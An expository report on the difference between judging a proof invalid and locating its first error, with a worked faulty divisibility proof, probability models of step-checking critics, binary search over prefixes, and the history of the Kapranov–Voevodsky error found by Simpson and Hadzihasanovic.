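# Locating the First Error in a Proof and Judging Whether the Proof Is Wrong

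## Background: proofs, steps, critics and one faulty example

A mathematical proof is an argument that starts from assumptions and accepted facts and reaches a theorem in a series of steps. Someone who checks a proof can give a verdict on the whole proof, valid or invalid, or can locate the first error, which is the earliest step that is false or does not follow from what comes before it. Referees and teachers have always done both, usually without separating them. The difference now matters in practice because language models write proofs in large numbers, other language models check them, and developers turn the results into training scores. Scoring the verdict can reward quite different behaviour from scoring the location.

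### Steps and what they rest on

A strict definition of proof goes back about a hundred years to David Hilbert. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates this definition, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ. Each Aᵢ either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, Aⱼ and Aⱼ ⇒ Aᵢ. The last statement is the theorem. The first error in a faulty sequence is the first Aᵢ that meets neither condition.

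Almost nobody writes mathematics this way. Ordinary proofs skip routine inferences, cite known results and combine several moves in one sentence. In this report, a step is one numbered unit of such a text, and someone has to decide where each step begins and ends. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 3,400 model-written solutions in which experts marked the first error. The models' own paragraph breaks were too uneven to use. Some solutions had short, incomplete fragments, while others put several inferences in one long paragraph. The team removed the breaks and had a language model insert new ones. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats such a step as a unit for annotation that is often too coarse for logical analysis, since a single step may substitute a value, expand a definition and change the goal. Dividing the text differently can change the step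 number of the first error, even though the mistake is the same.

A step in a proof can depend on any of the earlier steps, not only the one just before it. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but is no longer enough if any member is removed. Drawing an arrow from each premise to the step that uses it turns the proof into a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops. A loop would be a circular argument, which is why Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, require an acyclic graph in the proof format they propose.

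Most steps need several premises, so Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, use a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several points. In their main example, about an odd function f with a continuous derivative, one lemma needs both f(0) = 0 and an application of the fundamental theorem of calculus. They note that one missing side condition, such as the continuity of an integrand, can make an automated prover reject otherwise sound reasoning.

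A graph shows which steps a mistake can affect, since only those that depend on it, directly or indirectly, are at risk, whereas in a plain list every later step looks equally suspect. The graph also helps with finding errors. When Mukherjee and colleagues had language models check each step against only its premises, instead of all the preceding text, the accuracy of error identification rose by 6 to 16 percentage points. They used school and competition problems and models that are now old, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

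### Critics, provers, proof checkers and rewards

A prover is a model that writes proofs or solutions. A critic is a language model that reads a proof or program and reports whether, where and why it is wrong; many papers call it a verifier or a judge. The critic that Barkallah and colleagues built uses the graph directly. A language model first rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks the modules one at a time, assuming for each that the modules it depends on are correct. In a final call, the model weighs the reported faults and returns a verdict at the strictness the user has set. On a faulty solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the critic picked out a single lemma. The argument for that lemma used an earlier result, that a certain set cannot contain both d and −d, as if it meant that all nonzero members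 of the set had the same sign.

A proof checker, by contrast, is a program that accepts or rejects a formal proof by fixed rules. The most relevant example here is the kernel of Lean, an interactive theorem prover. A user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and builds the proof with tactics, commands that simplify the current goal, split it or close it. Every tactic has to produce a proof term, a complete formal object, and the kernel only checks these terms, so a bug in a tactic cannot make it accept a false theorem. However, the kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so it also accepts a correct proof of a badly translated statement. Lean users must therefore distinguish whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

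Reinforcement learning trains a model using scores, called rewards. The model makes many attempts, which a program, a person or another model scores, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents the method as a framework for sequential decisions with delayed consequences. Proofs fit that description because an error in the second line may not show until the last line, or may never show.

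The comparison between two kinds of reward for mathematical reasoning goes back to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). In one set-up, the model writes 96 solutions to a grade-school problem, a program discards those with the wrong final number, and the model learns to imitate the rest. This is an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. In another, people mark the first major mistake in sample solutions, and a second model learns from these marks to score steps. The model writing the solution then proposes 96 candidates for each next step and continues from the one with the highest score. This is a process reward because it is computed from judgments on single steps.

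*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) contains about the simplest formulas for the two:

- outcome reward = 1 if the final answer matches the reference, otherwise 0
- process reward = number of correct steps ÷ total number of steps

The same study also combines the two rewards, with weight λ on the process reward and 1 − λ on the outcome reward. An outcome reward is hard to cheat if the program that checks the answer is trustworthy, but, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, it carries no information about which steps helped. Process rewards are more detailed, but they usually come from a trained model, which can be biased or open to exploitation. They also take more work to set up. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) could check final answers automatically but needed human labellers to judge the steps. The labellers produced about 800,000 labels across 75,000 solutions,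 and could mark an ambiguous step "neutral" instead of giving a yes-or-no judgment.

Every attempted proof of a given theorem ends with the same line, so a prover can't learn from a reward that checks only that line. The outcome reward must instead be based on a verdict on the whole proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to list a proof's faults and score it: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps. They then trained a prover with that score as its reward.

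### A faulty proof of a true theorem

The following short proof serves as the running example.

**Theorem.** If n is an odd integer, then n³ − n is divisible by 24.

1. n³ − n = (n − 1)n(n + 1).
2. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both divisible by 4.
3. So (n − 1)(n + 1) is divisible by 16.
4. So n³ − n is divisible by 8.
5. One of any three consecutive integers is divisible by 3.
6. Since 8 and 3 are coprime (they share no factor except 1), 24 divides n³ − n.

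The theorem is true. For example, when n is 3, 5 or 7, n³ − n is 24, 120 or 336, all multiples of 24. But the proof as written is invalid, and its first error is step 2. With n = 3, the two neighbours are 2 and 4, and 4 does not divide 2. Step 2 fails for every odd n, because n − 1 and n + 1 differ by 2, and two multiples of 4 cannot differ by 2.

Step 3 is an inherited error, a false step that follows correctly from an earlier false step. If both factors were multiples of 4, their product would be a multiple of 16, but for n = 3 the product is 8. Step 3 holds for some odd numbers. For example, n = 7 gives 48 and n = 9 gives 80, both multiples of 16, so a reader who checks only n = 7 and n = 9 will not find the error.

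Step 4 is true and follows from steps 1 and 3, so checking either its truth or the inference finds no fault. However, the proof's only argument for it relies on two false statements. Step 5 is a general fact about integers that does not depend on step 2 or 3, so the mistake does not affect it. Step 6 draws a correct conclusion from steps 1, 4 and 5, but it has the same weakness as step 4 because it relies on that step.

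| Step | Rests on | True for every odd n? | Follows from what it rests on? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | yes | yes | correct |
| 2 | n is odd | no | no | first error |
| 3 | step 2 | no | yes | inherited error |
| 4 | steps 1 and 3 | yes | yes | true, with false support |
| 5 | no earlier step | yes | yes | untouched |
| 6 | steps 1, 4 and 5 | yes | yes | true, with partly false support |

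One line can replace steps 2 and 3: since n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, one is divisible by 4 and the other by 2, so their product is divisible by 8. The other four steps can stay word for word. Step 2 is therefore a harmless error, meaning a wrong step whose removal or small repair leaves the conclusion supported. A fatal error breaks that support, and no small repair can restore it. Calling an error harmless means the proof is easy to repair, but it does not change the verdict. On the three-level scale of Shao and colleagues, one grader could defend a score of 0.5 for this proof because the plan is sound, and another could defend 0 because the central divisibility claim is false.

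The two kinds of reward also differ on the example. Checking the last line gives 1, while a strict verdict on the proof gives 0. The fraction of correct steps is 4/6 if "correct" means true and 5/6 if it means following from the step's premises. Other conventions for the steps after a first error give other values.

This small example is of a common type. Zheng and colleagues examined solutions by open models of the time that had reached the right final answer. They found at least one wrong step in 7 of 200 solutions to grade-school problems and in 259 of 500 solutions to problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions.

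### What a location is worth to someone who relies on the proof

A bare verdict of "wrong" gives people who build on a proof little help in deciding what to do next. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, describes a study in which a language model searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 recent papers. The model found none in about 36% of the papers. In about 28% the theorem failed only when read literally, and the intended meaning was clear. In about 30% the error had a simple repair, and in about 6% a central claim needed reworking. A verdict of "wrong" would cover the last three groups, though fewer than one in ten of those papers had the serious kind of error. The study does not measure how often models find the first error in a proof, because the counterexamples concern theorem statements and not single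 steps.

Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in a 2023 paper was right but had not located an error. A language model located one in the proof of Theorem 17 and explained that the proof misdescribed the kernels of certain transformations. The model flagged mistakes in five of a few dozen published papers. Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand, but the number of mistakes the model missed is unknown.

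Locating an error also lets the reader see what can stay. In user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), which checks natural-language proofs with the help of Lean, experts found at least one wrong step in 57 of 137 proofs, but most of the text in a faulty proof was usually fine. Across all the proofs, they judged 1,038 steps correct, 117 wrong and 4 too ambiguous to decide.

The supply of readers is limited, too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems, and Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three for errors within 24 hours. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to releases on this scale because mathematics relies on people reading, criticising and absorbing proofs, and human attention is scarce. That scarcity is a reason to report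 where a proof fails, although better error reports would not satisfy DeMillo and Lipton, who complain that mechanical solving bypasses understanding. A reader who is told that the proof about n³ − n fails at step 2 can confirm it in seconds by trying n = 3. If told only that the proof is invalid, the same reader would have to go through all six steps, and testing the theorem on examples would never reveal the fault, because the theorem is true.

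## Why naming the first error asks for more than a verdict

For a proof with steps s₁, …, sₙ, let eᵢ = 1 if step i is false or does not follow from what precedes it, and eᵢ = 0 otherwise. The verdict and the first error are two functions of this list of zeros and ones:

- The verdict is V = max(e₁, …, eₙ), so V = 1 means invalid and V = 0 means valid.
- The first-error index K is the smallest i with eᵢ = 1. If every eᵢ is 0, K takes the value "none".

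The proof about n³ − n gives the list 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so V = 1 and K = 2. Marking the inherited error in step 3 as 0 would change neither V nor K. Zheng and colleagues use an equivalent definition but count steps from 0 and write −1 for a solution without errors, so their label for this proof would be 1.

Anyone who knows the position of the first error, K, also knows the verdict, V, because a proof is invalid exactly when it has a first error. But knowing V is not always enough to know K. A 20-step proof has 21 possible values of K, one for each step and one for no error, and 20 of them give the verdict "invalid". The verdict provides at most one bit of information. If the first error is equally likely to be at any of the 20 steps, a reader who knows only that the proof is invalid needs another log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits to locate it.

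In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on verdicts alone and found that it did not learn to locate the first error. They label each prefix, meaning the first t steps of a solution, with Yₜ = max(e₁, …, eₜ). The model had to estimate an error probability for every prefix, but the training signal only compared the highest estimate with whether the final answer was wrong. On faulty solutions, the model soon gave estimates near zero for all the early prefixes and a high estimate for the last one. This fits the training signal, because a high estimate on the last prefix is enough to get the verdict right, but it doesn't help find the error.

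### One refutation or many clearances

A reader can reject a proof after finding any one faulty step, but has to check all n steps to accept it. To name step k as the first error, the reader has to refute step k and also check that steps 1 to k − 1 are correct.

| Claim about a 20-step proof | What the reader has to establish |
|---|---|
| The proof is invalid | one step is faulty |
| The first error is step 12 | steps 1 to 11 are sound and step 12 is faulty |
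| The proof is valid | all 20 steps are sound |

The number of extra checks needed to locate the first error therefore depends on where it is. Naming an error in step 1 takes no more checks than rejecting the proof, while naming one in the last step takes as many as accepting the proof would.

A reader of the proof about n³ − n might start with step 3, see that it fails for n = 3, and correctly reject the proof. That failure is enough to justify the verdict. But if the reader also reports step 3 as the first error, the report is wrong, and only checking step 2 would reveal that.

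Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a critic on the rule that one serious error is enough to reject a solution. One component splits a solution in two, splits the parts again, and looks for possible errors in every piece and in the whole. Another judges separately whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. Each proposed error has a probability of being serious, and the highest of these is the rejection score. No component has to check that the steps before a confirmed error are correct, so that error may not be the first.

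They also compared how well one model judged whole solutions and single proposed errors on research-level problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is chance). It was 0.68 for whole solutions and 0.90 for proposed errors. Much of the difficulty is therefore in searching for errors. Claiming that an error is the first requires searching all the earlier steps and finding none, a result that is harder to trust than finding an error.

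Nie and colleagues wanted to keep invalid solutions away from busy experts without rejecting the rare valid ones, and the order of the errors doesn't matter for that purpose. With the same low limit on wrongly rejected solutions, their system let an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions reach the experts than voting among repeated verdicts did.

### A 20-step proof with one error

Suppose a critic judges each step of a 20-step proof. It flags a sound step with probability 0.02 and a faulty step with probability 0.8, independently of its other judgments. Only step 12 is faulty. The critic rejects the proof if it flags any step, and it names the earliest flagged step as the first error.

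The critic stays silent only if it passes all 19 sound steps and misses step 12. It names the right step only if it passes steps 1 to 11 and then flags step 12. So:

- P(alarm) = 1 − 0.98¹⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.86
- P(names step 12) = 0.98¹¹ × 0.8 ≈ 0.64
- P(passes a clean 20-step proof) = 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

In about 22% of readings, the critic correctly rejects the faulty proof but points to the wrong step. In 20% of readings, it flags a sound step before step 12, and in the other 2%, it misses step 12 and flags a later sound step. A score based on verdicts counts all of these readings as successes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a benchmark for advanced proofs, includes an expert's comment with each proof so that graders can tell whether a critic found the mathematical problem or merely guessed the right verdict.

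A critic that never missed a faulty step would reject this proof every time, but if its false alarm rate stayed the same, it would still name step 12 in only 80% of readings. For the original critic, the probability of an alarm is 0.86 wherever the single error is, but the probability of naming the error falls from 0.80 if it is in step 1 to 0.54 if it is in step 20.

False alarms also add up as proofs get longer. The same critic would pass a clean 100-step proof only 13% of the time. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) showed language models physics solutions one more step at a time and rejected a solution after a single flag. Depending on the model, 18% to 97% of clean solutions survived.

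### When the judgments are not independent

Independence means that a flag on one step is no evidence about the critic's judgment of any other step, which is unlikely to be true of real critics. A critic that misunderstands a definition may flag every step that uses it. As an extreme case, suppose the critic flags all the sound steps in 2% of readings and none of them in the other 98%. The false-alarm rate for each step is still 2%, but the critic now passes a clean proof with probability 0.98. On the faulty proof, it names step 12 with probability 0.98 × 0.8 ≈ 0.78 and raises an alarm with probability 0.80. Compared with the independent case, it is slightly less likely to reject the faulty proof but considerably more likely to locate the error correctly.

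The probability of naming step 12 is between 0.58 and 0.80, however the judgments on different steps depend on one another. It cannot exceed the detection rate of 0.80, and false alarms on the first eleven steps can lower it by at most 11 × 0.02 = 0.22.

The example also treats steps 13 to 20 as sound, but in a real proof they may build on the mistake. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) calls this the central difficulty of locating errors, because the first visible inconsistency can come after the step that caused it. If the critic flagged each of the eight later steps with probability 0.5, it would reject the proof more than 99.9% of the time but still name step 12 only 64% of the time.

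Reading the proof several times is an obvious remedy, and here independence matters even more. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a model of repeated checks in which a correct candidate passes each check with probability a and an incorrect one with a lower probability b. The probabilities of passing k checks in a row are then aᵏ and bᵏ. For the critic above, a = 0.98 and b = 0.2, so a faulty step survives three checks with probability 0.008 and a sound one with probability 0.94. How the critic combines the readings makes a large difference:

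| Rule for flagging a step | Rejects the faulty proof | Names step 12 | Passes a clean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Three readings, one flag is enough | 0.997 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Three readings, at least two flags | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

If a single flag from any reading is enough, the critic is almost certain to reject the faulty proof, but it names the right step less often than before. A majority vote improves all three numbers. Both results depend on the assumption that all wrong steps are equally hard to catch and that each reading is independent of the others. If the critic overlooks step 12 because it holds a mistaken belief about the mathematics, it will probably overlook that step in all three readings. If the three readings always agree, the numbers match those in the first row.

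### Binary search over prefixes

Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it as well. The labels Y₁, …, Yₙ are therefore a run of zeros followed by a run of ones, and K is the place where they switch. With a reliable test for whether a prefix contains an error, a reader can find that place by halving the range again and again. A 31-step proof has 32 possible answers (31 steps and "none"), and 2⁵ = 32, so five tests are enough. If the first error is step 12, the search goes like this:

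| Prefix tested | Result | First error must be in |
|---|---|---|
| steps 1–16 | contains an error | 1–16 |
| steps 1–8 | clean | 9–16 |
| steps 1–12 | contains an error | 9–12 |
| steps 1–10 | clean | 11–12 |
| steps 1–11 | clean | 12 |

Binary search still has to clear the earlier steps, because the last test can only come out clean if all eleven steps are sound. The five prefixes contain 57 steps in total, while someone reading in order would reach the error after 12. Binary search saves tests, which helps when a call to a model costs about the same for a short text as for a long one. *Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (2026) avoids the search by having a model judge every prefix in parallel in a single run. The model is told to answer "Correct" unless it can point to a concrete error in the part it sees, which should reduce false alarms but increase misses.

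*Verify to Amplify* (2026) uses a narrower test, in which the judge sees a prefix whose earlier steps are guaranteed to be right and evaluates only the last step. This makes each judgment easier, but in practice the guarantee is only as reliable as the earlier judgments.

Binary search can fail because the test is noisy. If each of the five answers is right with probability 0.9, all five are right with probability 0.59. One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and the ordinary method never returns to the other. If the errors are independent, asking each question five times and taking the majority raises the probability of success to about 0.96 but takes 25 calls.

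Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, study the more realistic case in which questions get harder near the point where the answer switches, such as estimating the dose of a substance that kills half of a population. Their algorithm finds a position where the probability of a "yes" is close to a chosen level. A close value is good enough for a lethal dose, but locating the first error exactly gives no credit for a near miss. Their method also requires that the probability of a "yes" never falls as the position increases, a condition that a critic would violate if it lost track of an early mistake in a long text.

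Another remedy is to let the search backtrack. In *Local Search with Correlated Randomness* (2026), the algorithm checks at each stage whether the target is still in the current interval, and returns to the previous, larger interval if the check fails. The errors may be correlated, but the analysis requires a bound on how probable each run of errors is, relative to a reference case with independent errors.

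Binary search can also fail because the test measures whether a solution can still be rescued, not whether its steps so far are correct. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, test a prefix by letting a model finish the solution k times, and treat the prefix as correct if any attempt reaches the known answer. For a solution of M steps, binary search takes on the order of k log M attempts instead of kM, assuming that the test has no false positives or negatives. But a model that receives steps 1 to 3 of the proof about n³ − n can ignore the false claims, prove divisibility by 8 properly and reach the right last line. Every prefix then passes, and the search finds no error. On a hard problem, a sound prefix may fail because the model cannot finish the solution, while a longer one passes because less work remains.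 The labels then switch back from 1 to 0, and discarding half of the steps is no longer justified.

Some labelling rules have the same effect on purpose. The instructions in *OPV* (2025), which presents a critic for long solutions, count a wrong step as correct if the solution accurately corrects it later. A faulty prefix can then become clean when it is extended to include the correction. Yeadon and colleagues instead mark the earliest false statement even when the solution repairs it, which preserves the run of zeros followed by ones. Jia and colleagues suggest drawing the argument as a graph and deleting whatever the solution has retracted. An error then remains in every larger graph that contains it, although not necessarily in every longer stretch of text.

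### Where one step ends and the next begins

Dividing the same proof into steps differently can change K but not V. In the proof about n³ − n, step 1 could be split into two steps, one for n³ − n = n(n² − 1) and one for factoring n² − 1. The first error would then be in step 3 instead of step 2. If the original steps 1 and 2 were merged instead, the first error would be in step 1. If the whole proof were a single step, the two tasks would be the same, because "the first error is step 1" would mean "the proof is invalid".

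Finer steps give a critic more places to choose from and may also produce more false alarms. If the 20 steps were split into 40 and the critic above kept its 2% false-alarm rate per step, it would pass a clean proof with probability 0.45 instead of 0.67. If the rate fell to 1% because the steps were half as long, the probability would stay at about 0.67. Critics are therefore hard to compare when they worked on texts that were divided differently.

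Dividing a solution into steps badly can even make a valid step look wrong. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that most systems divide solutions by fixed rules such as line breaks, and that trained models sometimes penalise a valid step because the division is awkwardly placed. For example, one step might divide by x − 1 and the next explain why x ≠ 1. A critic that sees only the first step has some reason to flag it. The choice of division can therefore change a critic's verdict even though it has no effect on whether the proof is correct.

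Yeadon and colleagues found that two adjacent steps were often both defensible as the first error. When they accepted answers within one step of the label, the critics' average score rose by 0.111, but the score expected from placing the same flags at random rose by 0.136. Wang and colleagues check in smaller units than the benchmark's steps, then translate the result back into those steps. Without the smaller units, the share of exactly right answers fell by about 20 percentage points with the stronger of the two models they tested.

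### Whether these are really two tasks

One could object that this is a single task scored in two ways. A critic that reports K has already reported V, and Wang and colleagues compute both accuracy scores from a single answer. Related abilities also tend to go together. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, models' accuracy in labelling steps and their accuracy in finding the first error correlated at 0.90. The strongest model still labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

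The objection holds for a perfect locator, which would get full marks on both scores. It also holds for a critic that gives reliable verdicts on any prefix of a proof, because a binary search can use five such verdicts to find the first error among 31 steps.

A critic that reaches a verdict without examining the steps can judge solutions well and still be unable to locate an error. Yeadon and colleagues considered a simple rule that rejects a solution exactly when its final answer differs from the known correct one. The rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.888, which is the average of the share of faulty solutions it rejects and the share of clean ones it passes. The best of eight language models working without the correct answer reached 0.844. The rule cannot locate any errors, so it would rank above all eight models on verdicts but last at locating them.

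## Knowing a proof is wrong without a wrong step to point to

A critic given the reference answer can detect that a proof is wrong without locating the error, just as a programmer with a failing test can know that code has a bug without knowing where. A mathematician can be in the same position when a claimed theorem has a known counterexample but nobody has found the error in its proof. In other proofs, no single line is wrong, but something is missing or the lines do not form a coherent argument.

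### Counterexamples to a theorem and counterexamples to a step

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) around a classroom discussion of Euler's formula for polyhedra, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher's proof removes one face, stretches the rest flat, divides the flat faces into triangles and takes the triangles away one at a time, on the claim that no removal changes V − E + F. Lakatos calls an example that refutes a step a local counterexample, and one that refutes the theorem a global counterexample. An example can be either or both:

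| Example | Refutes a step? | Refutes the formula? |
|---|---|---|
| taking a triangle from the middle of the flat network | yes | no |
| a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside (16 − 24 + 12 = 4) | yes | yes |
| a cylinder (0 − 2 + 3 = 1) | apparently not | yes |

Taking a triangle from the middle removes a face but no edge or vertex, so the total changes. The proof must therefore specify the order of removal, but this doesn't refute the formula. The flattening step fails for the hollow cube because the cube's inner surface is a separate piece. The cylinder is harder to deal with because it has no vertices and hence no diagonals to draw, so a step about diagonals is vacuously true. The class then has to look for an unstated assumption.

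In the proof about n³ − n, the number 3 is a local counterexample to step 2, and no global counterexample exists because the theorem is true. When a global counterexample does exist, it shows that the proof is wrong but not which step fails first. That step may be easy to find if the theorem is about integers, because a reader can substitute the counterexample into each line and stop at the first one that fails. In advanced mathematics, though, readers often cannot evaluate each line on the counterexample.

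In an essay on errors in mathematical papers, the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes local errors from global ones. A local error is in a particular step, while a global error shows in what the argument as a whole would achieve. Readers can look for global errors without going line by line, by asking whether the same argument would also prove something known to be false, or whether it ever uses a hypothesis the theorem needs.

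The proof about n³ − n fails a test of this kind. Step 3 gives divisibility by 16 and step 5 gives divisibility by 3, so together they would show that 48 divides n³ − n for every odd n. But 3³ − 3 is 24, which 48 does not divide. At least one of steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 must be wrong, but the test does not show which. It also rules out any repair of step 2 that keeps step 3.

### Twenty-two years between a counterexample and a faulty sentence

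The best-documented case of a proof known to be wrong without an identified wrong step comes from homotopy theory, which studies spaces up to continuous deformation. Spaces that are equivalent in this sense have the same homotopy type. Alexander Grothendieck proposed describing homotopy types by algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids, which consist of objects, arrows between objects, arrows between those arrows, and so on, with every arrow reversible in a suitable sense. In *∞-groupoids and homotopy types*, Kapranov and Voevodsky (1991) claimed to prove that strict ∞-groupoids are enough to do this. The laws for combining arrows hold exactly in a strict ∞-groupoid, but only up to a further arrow in a weak one.

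In 1998 Carlos Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, proved that this cannot be true, because no strict ∞-groupoid describes the ordinary sphere. The main reason is a short calculation. Let a and b be arrows from an identity arrow to itself, and let e be the identity at that level. There are two ways to combine such arrows, ∗₀ and ∗₁, and in a strict structure they satisfy an exact interchange law:

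(a ∗₀ b) ∗₁ (c ∗₀ d) = (a ∗₁ c) ∗₀ (b ∗₁ d)

Inserting e, which changes nothing, gives

a ∗₁ b = (a ∗₀ e) ∗₁ (e ∗₀ b) = (a ∗₁ e) ∗₀ (e ∗₁ b) = a ∗₀ b

Inserting e on the other sides gives a ∗₁ b = b ∗₀ a, so the order of a and b never matters. On the sphere, swapping the order has a nonzero effect, called the Whitehead bracket, which a strict structure cannot represent.

Simpson's proof uses only properties that Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed for their way of turning groupoids into spaces, so it covers every construction with those properties. Because it does not go through their construction, it identifies no faulty step. It shows only that if Propositions 2.7 and 3.5 of their paper are true, then Corollary 3.8 is false. The original argument was unclear about identity arrows, and Simpson conjectured that it actually proved a different theorem, in which identities hold only weakly.

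Voevodsky described these years in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), an essay for the Institute for Advanced Study. He and Kapranov had discussed a similar objection earlier and decided that it did not threaten their proof, and he remained certain of the result until late 2013. He gives two reasons why the matter stayed unsettled for so long. First, Simpson had not shown where the mistake was, so it could have been in either his paper or theirs. Second, Kapranov and Voevodsky had strong reputations, and although other researchers stopped using the result, nobody openly challenged them on it.

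Specialists were slow to agree on where the error was, even after they had accepted that the proof was wrong. In *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017), Simon Henry reported that most people seemed to believe Simpson but that, as far as Henry knew, it was still unclear where the mistake was. A year later, in *Regular polygraphs and the Simpson conjecture* (2018), Henry wrote that the main problem was underestimating the complexity of pasting diagrams, the patterns by which higher arrows fit together.

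Hadzihasanovic (2020), in *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, finally identified the faulty sentence. The original argument had two halves, one linking spaces to an intermediate structure and the other linking that structure to strict ∞-groupoids. Simpson's result implied that at least one half was wrong. Hadzihasanovic proved a version of the first half, so the fatal mistake had to be in the second, and traced it to the proof of Lemma 3.4. A sentence there begins "Therefore there exists a sequence of 'elementary' transformations" and asserts that such a sequence always connects two diagrams of a certain kind. Hadzihasanovic disproved this claim by using the same exact commutativity as Simpson to build two diagrams on the sphere that no such sequence connects.

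Others had already suspected this lemma. In the first half of the paper, Kapranov and Voevodsky had also chosen a class of diagrams that is not closed under several natural operations. Hadzihasanovic calls that choice flawed, but using a different class saved the main idea. Someone looking for the earliest fault might therefore have stopped at the choice of diagrams and missed the sentence that made the theorem fail.

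Voevodsky's essay also describes errors whose location was known. Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of Lemma 1.1 of a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, soon after the paper appeared. People knew what they had to replace, but the work was hard. The new proof, made public in 1993, replaced one paragraph with thirty pages.

### What to believe before anyone finds the error

Two proofs with contradictory conclusions cannot both be correct. Suppose a reader gives the original proof a probability p of being correct and the refutation a probability q, and treats the two judgments as independent before noticing the contradiction. Ruling out the case in which both are correct gives

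P(original proof correct) = p(1 − q) ÷ (1 − pq)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.95, the original proof is correct with probability 0.04 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 0.17. The refutation is correct with probability 0.79, and in the remaining 4% of cases both are flawed. If p and q are both 0.9, each proof is correct with probability 0.47, which is close to the situation Voevodsky described, where either paper could have been wrong.

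A reader in 1998 had reasons to find the refutation more credible. Simpson pointed to earlier results of the same kind, including one by Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins for groupoids whose arrows have exact inverses. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) showed that, for three-level groupoids whose spaces are simply connected (every loop can shrink to a point), Kapranov and Voevodsky's weaker inverses give no additional homotopy types. Several refutations are stronger evidence than one, but if they all depend on the same algebraic fact, they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent proofs.

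A failed search for the error is weaker evidence that a proof is correct when the reader was likely to miss any error there was. On the figures above, the original proof is flawed with probability 0.83. If a reader would find an existing error with probability 0.3 and finds none, the probability of a flaw falls only to 0.78. If the reader would have found it with probability 0.9, the probability falls to 0.33. The lower detection rate is more realistic for Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper, which gave few details about very intricate objects. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that Voevodsky sifted through the details for years without much progress. Because he was rereading the same argument, those years amount to far fewer independent searches than their number suggests.

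It was therefore reasonable to stop relying on the theorem long before 2020. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page for Voevodsky now warns readers that Simpson showed the main theorem to be false, a warning that can be given without locating the error. But a reader who knew only that the theorem was false couldn't tell which of the paper's lemmas were safe to use.

### Faults that belong to no single line

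Some faults are hard to assign to a step even after a reader understands them completely. Consider this proof that n² ≥ n for every integer n:

1. If n ≥ 1, multiplying both sides by n gives n² ≥ n.
2. If n ≤ −1, then n² is positive and n is negative, so n² ≥ n.
3. So n² ≥ n for every integer n.

All three lines are true, but the proof omits n = 0. By the definition used so far, the first error is step 3, because it does not follow from steps 1 and 2. The actual mistake is the missing line for n = 0, which should come before step 3. If the writer had stopped after step 2, no written step would be wrong.

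In a circular argument, the location of the first error depends on the order of presentation. Let A be the statement "if n² is even, then n is even" and B the statement "if n is odd, then n² is odd". They are contrapositives, so each follows from the other. A text that derives A from B, and then B from A, contains only true statements and valid inferences, yet it proves neither A nor B. One could call the derivation of A the first error, since it uses B before B has been proved. If the two derivations were swapped, the first error would be the derivation of B. The fault is that each derivation relies on the other, and an independent proof of either statement removes it. A critic that checks each derivation while assuming its premises would pass both, unless it also checked for circularity.

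A proof can also be wrong because it proves a different statement from the one intended. Someone who wants to show that if 4 divides n², then n is even might write "Let n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², so 4 divides n²." The algebra is correct, but it proves the converse. One reader could mark "Let n = 2k" as the first error because it assumes what the writer wanted to show. Another could accept every line and object only to the unwritten claim that these lines prove the theorem.

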